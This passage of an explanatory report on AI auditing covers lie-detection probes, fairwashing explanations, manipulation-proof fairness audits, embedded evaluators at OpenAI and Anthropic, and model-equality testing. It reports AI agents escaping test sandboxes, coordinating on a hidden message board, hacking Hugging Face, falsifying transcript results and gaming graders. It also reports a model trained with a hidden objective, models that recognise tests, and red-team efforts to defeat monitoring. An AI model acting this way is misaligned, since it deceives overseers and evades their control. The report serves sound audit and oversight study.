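A single hidden layer made the largest difference, and the deeper layers added little. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 conversations.

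More data, in the amounts tested, could make up for less access with Mistral but not with Qwen. For Mistral, 3,000 conversations with word probabilities gave a score of 0.883, and 180 conversations with one hidden layer gave 0.884, so an auditor who could not get the hidden layer could have made up for it with about 2,800 more conversations. For Qwen, 3,000 conversations with word probabilities gave 0.884, while 100 with the hidden layer gave 0.983.

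Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three unfamiliar kinds of lie: the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, chose a different answer to such a question than it did under neutral conditions, or described its own character falsely. With full access and 3,000 conversations, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On changed answers to hazardous questions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

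Extra training data made this problem worse. With full access, going from 100 to 3,000 training conversations raised the average score on familiar lies from 0.94 to 0.99, but lowered it on unfamiliar lies from about 0.70 to 0.67. An auditor who tested only on familiar lies would have thought the probes were improving. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie, which would not help when a model lies for another reason. Auditors worried about deception mostly want to catch lies that nobody asked for, so the scores on unfamiliar lies are probably a better guide to real audits.

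### How far the results apply

Goyal and colleagues warn that their three tasks do not represent all audits, and that they tested large models on only one task, with benchmark data. In the first two tasks, their probes learned from more than a thousand classifiers similar to those in the test. A real auditor lacks this advantage, because nobody has a thousand closed hiring tools with known fairness gaps to learn from. However, a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores may understate what an auditor could do.

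The deepest access Goyal and colleagues tested was to activations. They did not test fine-tuning, training data or internal documents, so the small benefit of access in the fairness task is not evidence against their value. This result does suggest that a regulator who wants to know only the size of a fairness gap should ask to run many realistic queries before asking for weights.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. This could help in negotiations with companies, which have granted outside evaluators very different terms.

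### Explanations that make a biased model look fair

An auditor who cannot inspect a model may ask the company to explain it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, demonstrated how a company could generate a misleading explanation automatically. They imagined a company facing complaints from a group of people who believe that its model discriminates. Their program, LaundryML, would help the company as follows:

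1. The program runs the biased model on the people who complained and records its decisions.
2. It searches for short lists of if-then rules that reproduce most of those decisions but have a smaller gap between the groups.
3. The company picks a list that looks fair and still matches the decisions well.
4. The company presents that list to the auditor as an explanation of its model.

LaundryML gives each list of rules a score, and lower is better:

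score = (1 − β) × share of decisions that differ + β × fairness gap + λ × number of rules

Raising β puts more weight on looking fair and less on matching the real model. The λ term keeps the list short enough for a person to read.

In one experiment, a biased model used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and its predictions showed a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best explanation of the model showed a gap of about 6 points and agreed with the model on 91% of people. For a model that predicted reoffending in Florida, the explanation cut the racial gap from 17 points to 8 but agreed with the model only 75% of the time, so an auditor who compared the two would find the explanation wrong for a quarter of the people. The 91% match is harder to challenge, because an honest summary of a complicated model would also be wrong in some cases.

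Explaining one decision at a time is even easier for a company. LaundryML searched for explanations of the model's rejections of 2,634 women whose nearest neighbours in the data showed a gap of more than 5 points. For every woman, it found an explanation that matched her rejection and had no gap.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading explanations can also fit later decisions about new people and work for models other than the one they were made for. They conclude that fairwashing will be hard to detect in practice. As with LIME and SHAP, though, an auditor who can query the real model can measure the gap in its decisions directly.

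### Why one explanation proves nothing

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that a single explanation from a remote service cannot rule out discrimination. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason.

For the proof, suppose a bank refuses a loan to a 62-year-old because of her age. To hide this, the bank needs a rule that ignores age and also rejects her, such as "refuse anyone without a savings account". Exactly half of all possible rules that ignore age reject her, so the bank can always find one. The explanation it gives fits both her circumstances and the decision, so she cannot tell that it is false.

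A second applicant can expose the lie. If a 49-year-old who is otherwise identical gets the loan, the savings account was not the real reason for the refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an "incoherent pair" and prove that every model that uses a forbidden characteristic has at least one. But finding a pair can take many attempts. They trained neural networks on a German credit dataset and treated four characteristics as forbidden (employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex combined with marital status). Replacing all four with another applicant's values changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

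If a random swap exposes the model with probability *q*, the chance of finding at least one incoherent pair in *k* attempts is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

To reach 99%, this formula gives about 107 attempts when all four characteristics change and about 1,700 when only sex and marital status do. Le Merrer and Trédan report higher numbers, 160 and 2,555, which do not follow from the formula. One rejected applicant could not realistically make this many attempts, but an auditor with a program and permission to use it easily could, unless the service limits or blocks repeated queries. The test detects only direct use of a forbidden characteristic, so a bank that never used race but relied on postcodes that closely correlate with it would produce no incoherent pairs.

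### Defences and what they assume

A company can also show the auditor a fair model and switch to an unfair one afterwards. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang propose "manipulation-proof" auditing to limit the damage. The auditor keeps every answer, so a later model that answers the same queries differently reveals the switch. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes software that chooses the queries by searching the models that fit the answers so far for one with a large fairness gap and one with a small gap. It then queries the company's model about a person on whom the two disagree, and the answer rules out at least one of them. Once all the remaining models have nearly the same gap, the company can't switch to a much less fair one without contradicting an earlier answer.

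*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) explains that this works only if the auditor knows what type of model the company uses and which group each person belongs to. Vendors often keep the type of model secret. Even if the auditor knows it, a very flexible model could match every recorded answer and still treat everyone else differently. The 2024 paper leaves open whether robust methods can be practical. Yan and Zhang's software also assumes only two groups, so the 2026 researchers could not run it on a version of the German credit data with four categories of sex and marital status.

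*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) addresses the case of a company that changes its answers during an audit to look fair. The auditor decides in advance which sets of answers an honest model could plausibly give. For example, an auditor with records of past loans might expect any serious credit model to predict most repayments correctly. If the company changes many answers to equalise approval rates, its apparent accuracy may fall below what the auditor considers plausible. If the auditor's expectations are wrong, an honest company with an unusual model could appear dishonest. A dishonest company may also escape detection if its altered answers remain plausible.

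Auditors can also pool their results, which helps when none of them has enough realistic queries. Hospitals and employers hold suitable records but often can't share them. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose a system called Auditopus, in which each auditor queries the model with its own records and shares only four totals: the number of queries about each of two groups and the number of positive decisions for each. The combined totals give the same gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions that a single auditor with all the records would find.

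Biswas and colleagues tested the idea on a language model that flagged toxic comments. It flagged comments about Muslims 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians, though this measure ignores whether the comments were actually toxic. With simple pooling, two dishonest auditors among 22 could invent totals that made the model look fair. Auditopus therefore collects results in rounds, limits how many queries each auditor can contribute per round, and gives less weight to auditors whose new totals are inconsistent with their earlier ones. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, Auditopus never passed a very or moderately unfair model as fair. It had more trouble with models close to the threshold for fairness, where a small error can change the verdict.

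Auditopus requires someone to approve the auditors and confirm their identities, and the honest auditors' records must together represent the people the model serves. Biswas and colleagues assume that dishonest auditors may work with the company but not with one another, which seems optimistic if the company recruited them all. They also assume that the company cannot tell audit queries from ordinary ones.

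### Searching for a hidden objective

The fairness experiments measured a definite quantity, but auditors may also need to find a problem without knowing what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to give answers likely to score well with the automated graders used in training, including answers that users would not want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

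This result fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with only queries. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so comparing them with the fourth team cannot show how much each of the two helped. Teams also differ in skill, and one model with one planted objective cannot represent all the problems an auditor might look for. The 56 models in AuditBench allow many more comparisons.

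### Models that react to the person asking

An audit can give a misleading result even when the company does not cheat, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly guessed that evaluators were testing it for political sycophancy and asked them to be honest about their intentions. The evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy".

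The user's identity can also affect a model's behaviour. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a study of whether models treat well-known AI researchers differently from other people. Transluce tested 280 identities on 24 models and four tasks, according to the newsletter *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (highlearningrate, 2026). The names of famous people in AI caused small but statistically significant changes in behaviour, often even when the model didn't mention recognising the user.

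Coding assistants such as Claude Code can receive a user's email address and keep notes on them from earlier sessions. According to Transluce's own account, *User awareness in frontier models*, Transluce gave the models similar information in its main tests: an email address and a memory file with the user's name and professional background. The file gave affiliations for people in AI and short job descriptions for everyone else, so some of the changes might be reactions to an employer or profession rather than a famous name. Transluce also ran a version with only the email address, which helps separate these explanations.

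Even small changes matter when an auditor is comparing models or checking whether a score falls below a threshold. A well-known evaluator working under their own name may get different results from an ordinary customer, without the company arranging it. The auditor can check for this by repeating the tests under several unfamiliar names. That requires accounts that don't reveal the auditor's identity, which are difficult to get if a company gives researchers access only through a special programme.

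An auditor with access to activations could also look inside the model for traces of the user's identity, as Casper and colleagues suggest doing for the user's politics. But given the lie-detection results, a probe that detects the famous names it was trained on may miss others, so the auditor would still need to compare how the model behaves with different users.

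## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside organisations examine more of their internal models and records and interview some of their staff. In 2026, both agreed to let evaluators work on their premises. These "embedded evaluators" can study models that the companies never release. But the companies choose the evaluators, agree what they may examine, and hold redaction rights, the contractual power to remove information from the evaluators' published reports.

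METR has worked inside both companies. It once explained, in the post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its work has since come much closer to auditing.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports that set out its evidence about the dangers of its own models. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people who use or oversee it. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this material, so readers would know which ones they could not check. A reviewer who relies on information from the company can catch bad reasoning and contradictions, but is less likely to catch a problem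 that the company never mentions.

For the next review, in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR also assessed the redactions in the public version. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

In May 2026, METR was more critical. It did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from "automated R&D", in which AI models do the research that produces better AI models. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

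That report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, and published only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of the excluded evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. Readers can't judge how open a report is by counting its redactions, because a company can also leave evidence out entirely.

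METR got deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The participating companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, which makes overlooking a risky model that runs only internally less likely. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

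METR's access has not increased with every project. For a September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. An evaluation by METR can therefore involve several months of reading internal records or two weeks of queries, and the company may have helped to write the summary.

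METR takes no payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies do give it access and free use of their models. This removes one of the usual doubts about commissioned audits, that the company being audited pays the auditor. METR still depends on the companies' goodwill, because it needs their permission to do this work.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

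In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

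The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, instead of the two originally planned for the end of July. OpenAI invited them back in early August to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data. In mid-August, after they complained in a second private report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The private reports therefore improved the evidence before anything became public, but only because OpenAI was willing to respond.

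The evaluators eventually had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, with raw chains of thought. Three people could not read all of this in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, so at least some of the analysis presumably ran on OpenAI's models, which may share blind spots with the agents under investigation.

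The agents had also falsified some of the recorded results in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were small and easy to notice, and they did not see any agent successfully alter the original source of the transcripts. More careful falsifications would be harder to find by reading transcripts, so an investigation like this also needs records that the agents cannot reach.

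### What the investigators could ask and publish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement excluded: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, how well OpenAI had investigated it and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

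Within those limits, the investigators told the public much that it hadn't known. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. Willison (2026), a software developer who had followed OpenAI's earlier disclosures, considered the number of agents the biggest revelation. The investigators estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and an unreleased model for most of the rest. They found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to trick the program that would grade their test.

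OpenAI published its own report the same day. The investigators had not seen it in advance, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a "swarm" of agents and gives a longer history, in which agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Other agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, almost a week after the investigators' period ended.

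Outsiders therefore have independent evidence of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why the company took so long to stop them. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident. But OpenAI brought in those advisers for its own investigation, and they did not publish a separate report alongside METR's.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

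METR's investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had affected "judgment calls" they made during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Even an honest evaluator has a reason to describe one incident more mildly if it wants to investigate the next, and readers cannot see the wording it rejected.

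### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. In an accord with the White House, companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR.

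EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, a workspace, and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto METR's reports. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

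Anthropic argues it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can instead read this material in confidence and share their evidence and reasoning with the public. Anthropic hopes evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as it does.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

Before Anthropic announced these terms, METR had begun a large assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly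 for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its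 models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Someone with access only to released models could not easily have reached the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models could be read as showing a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. This shows what embedded evaluators can contribute, but it also means that outsiders can't repeat the most important measurements themselves.

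### What Anthropic redacted

The rest of the evidence is harder to judge. METR explains at the top of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them.

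Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if the evidence describes what makes AI research faster, publishing it could worsen the risk that METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table or another part of the report describes every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to keep secret. The table shows readers where evidence is missing, but they can't use it to check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. This is a concern because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had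 several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it.

According to Mowshowitz, the redacted parts included an analysis of bottlenecks. METR had found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This finding may matter more for the future than the estimate of current speed, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the report.

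### A public claim and its private version

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private text, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

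According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3, and would not have known that Anthropic thought the factor might already have passed two.

Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, even though METR estimated a factor of two. METR's figure covers acceleration from all causes, so if AI was responsible for 80% of an increase from 1 to 2, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8. METR also made its estimate in October, when Anthropic had newer models than those in the August report. But the statement left out how close Anthropic's estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. The auditor could find these omissions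 only by comparing two versions of a document, not by querying Claude.

The difference also affects how Anthropic applies its own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the longer assessment on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Cotra read the longer assessment by METR colleagues alongside Anthropic's safety policy and went further, judging that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

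### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreed separate tasks with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that OpenAI uses to align and control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

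METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks and OpenAI's monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. In an earlier test, which METR published in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

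Goodfire will study models' internal computations during training. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is more like contract work than an outside assessment. He adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

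Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, beginning in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

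Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This limit is severe because an internal-only model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce discovered that a similar model was deceptive, it could inform the committee but not the public.

| Terms | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
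| Scope | METR's assessments of risk, beginning with the acceleration of AI research | Apollo Research: subversion. METR: one training run and monitoring. Transluce: internal alignment tests. Goodfire: models' internal workings |
| Duration | Ongoing access promised; METR's first large assessment took eleven weeks | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Payment | None to METR, which gets free use of models | None to METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
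| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools, company equipment and a workspace | Selected models, records and staff; Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like" |
| Redaction | Any non-public information in the November reports; METR may disclose that this happened and whether it mattered | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo Research and Transluce may explain how this affected their conclusions |
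| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research will publish two reports; Transluce may publish results only on released models |

### Publishing what employees say

Apollo Research may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally states that the information is correct. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo Research finds logs that prove it, it can publish the finding. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's claim.

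Some rule of this kind makes sense, because employees can be wrong or know only part of the story, and they may speak more openly if a casual remark won't appear in a public report. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over facts that aren't recorded in writing. Readers who learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something won't know whether it was a trivial misunderstanding or a serious failure.

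OpenAI is also not allowed to redact a finding from Apollo Research's reports simply because it is unfavourable. This is a useful protection, but OpenAI is still allowed to remove confidential evidence that supports such a finding. If it did, the public would read the criticism without that evidence, and OpenAI could dismiss it more easily.

### Critics of OpenAI's narrower access

Several researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If Apollo Research hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.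 None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and the Hugging Face breach supports this. An OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board in May, but the information did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. An evaluator who could read internal messages or talk to anyone might have come across such a warning. One who could interview only approved people about an agreed topic would have been less likely to find it, because neither the evaluator nor the managers who drew up the list would have known to ask about it.

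Internal messages also contain personal matters, legal advice and commercial secrets unrelated to safety, so a company has reasons not to show all of them to outside evaluators. OpenAI didn't give NPR this reason, but said that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to people who were not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing its main safety claims.

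Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because no one forced OpenAI to create it, and he considers all four organisations good choices. But he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Transluce describes the pilot as a first step and hopes to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. Whether OpenAI grants the broader access will be better evidence of its intentions than the September promise or the November terms.

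### Why evaluators want to work inside companies

Apollo Research makes the case for embedding in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
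- The danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
- A model may recognise a test and behave differently.

The Hugging Face breach fits the first two reasons well. The model mainly responsible was never meant for release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it, and part of the failure was how OpenAI handled early warnings. Apollo Research has an interest in the argument, since it was already trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument. That doesn't weaken the argument, but it is a reason to look at the conditions Apollo Research sets for itself. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. The paper proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators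 then try to verify or disprove.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for this. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra points out that companies don't usually make claims precise enough to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model can also learn to do well on the available tests. Two competent financial auditors with the same records should reach similar conclusions, but two experts who read the same evidence about an AI model may disagree completely. The public therefore needs to see the evidence as well as the experts' verdict.

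For its November assessment, METR had skilled staff, rare access and the freedom to state its conclusions, but it reached them largely by judgement, from evidence that most other experts cannot read. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's programme that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If Anthropic gave a second organisation the same hidden evidence and asked it to work separately, agreement between the two would give outsiders more reason to trust the conclusions.

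### The fear of capture

An auditor is "captured" when it comes to serve the interests of the organisation it is supposed to check. This can happen without bribery, through friendship, shared beliefs or the wish to keep its access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and authority.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff. Gyges notes that accountants would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and thinks that many METR employees would fail such a test for Anthropic. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, which would exclude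 a paid consultant more easily than a close friend. OpenAI's protocols include sections on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which could help with evaluators who later want jobs at the company.

METR's published work gives some evidence against capture. In May it said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and in November it publicly questioned Anthropic's wording and its view of the early-warning threshold. A fully captured evaluator would be very unlikely to do this. But METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important question, whether the risk was low, and outsiders can't test that judgement. METR's admission about the Hugging Face investigation also suggests that concern for the relationship can have a small influence on an honest evaluator's choices.

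The staffing problem should be easier to solve. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Still, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying one question at Anthropic, and verifying every safety practice at the company would take far more. Hiring more people also increases the number who know the company's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target.

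The evaluators' lack of authority is the hardest problem for them to solve themselves. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The objection stands even if METR produces good findings, because the real test would come when METR wanted to publish something that could seriously damage the company. The right to disclose redactions and refusals gives evaluators some leverage, since a company that suddenly restricts them may have to explain why. This leverage depends on customers, investors or governments noticing the disclosure, and on the company caring how they react.

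## Cryptographic and hardware proof of which model was tested

The model an evaluator examines inside an AI company may not be the one that answers the company's customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling anyone. It could send some requests to a smaller or older model, store the weights at lower precision (known as quantization), skip some of the model's layers, drop the start of a long conversation, reduce the model's reasoning effort, or return a saved answer to a similar question. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, points out that a company could also use a more expensive model to inflate its test results. Even if the developer is honest, a routing service that passes requests on to models could swap in a cheaper one, and an attacker could tamper with the replies,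 according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

Outsiders can look for signs of a swap in the answers, or they can ask the provider for evidence that is hard to forge.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A single answer reveals little, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and an honest service can answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers at once. One set comes from a reference, such as a copy of an open-weight model that the auditor runs, and the other comes from the service. In their main simulations, the test works roughly as follows:

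1. The auditor sends 25 short passages from Wikipedia to both and asks for a continuation, about ten times for each passage. This gives 250 answers from each source, with at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer.
2. For every two answers to the same passage, a program counts the positions at which they have the same token.
3. The program calculates the difference between the two sets:

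difference = average match within the reference set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

4. To find out how large a difference chance alone can produce, the program draws two sets of answers from the reference model 1,000 times and calculates the difference each time. If the service's difference is larger than 95% of these, the auditor concludes that the service is not running the reference model.

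If both sets come from the same model, answers match between the sets about as often as within them, so the difference is close to zero. The test wrongly fails a faithful service 5% of the time. An auditor who can't collect many reference answers can instead shuffle the answers between the two existing sets, though the test may then miss more changes.

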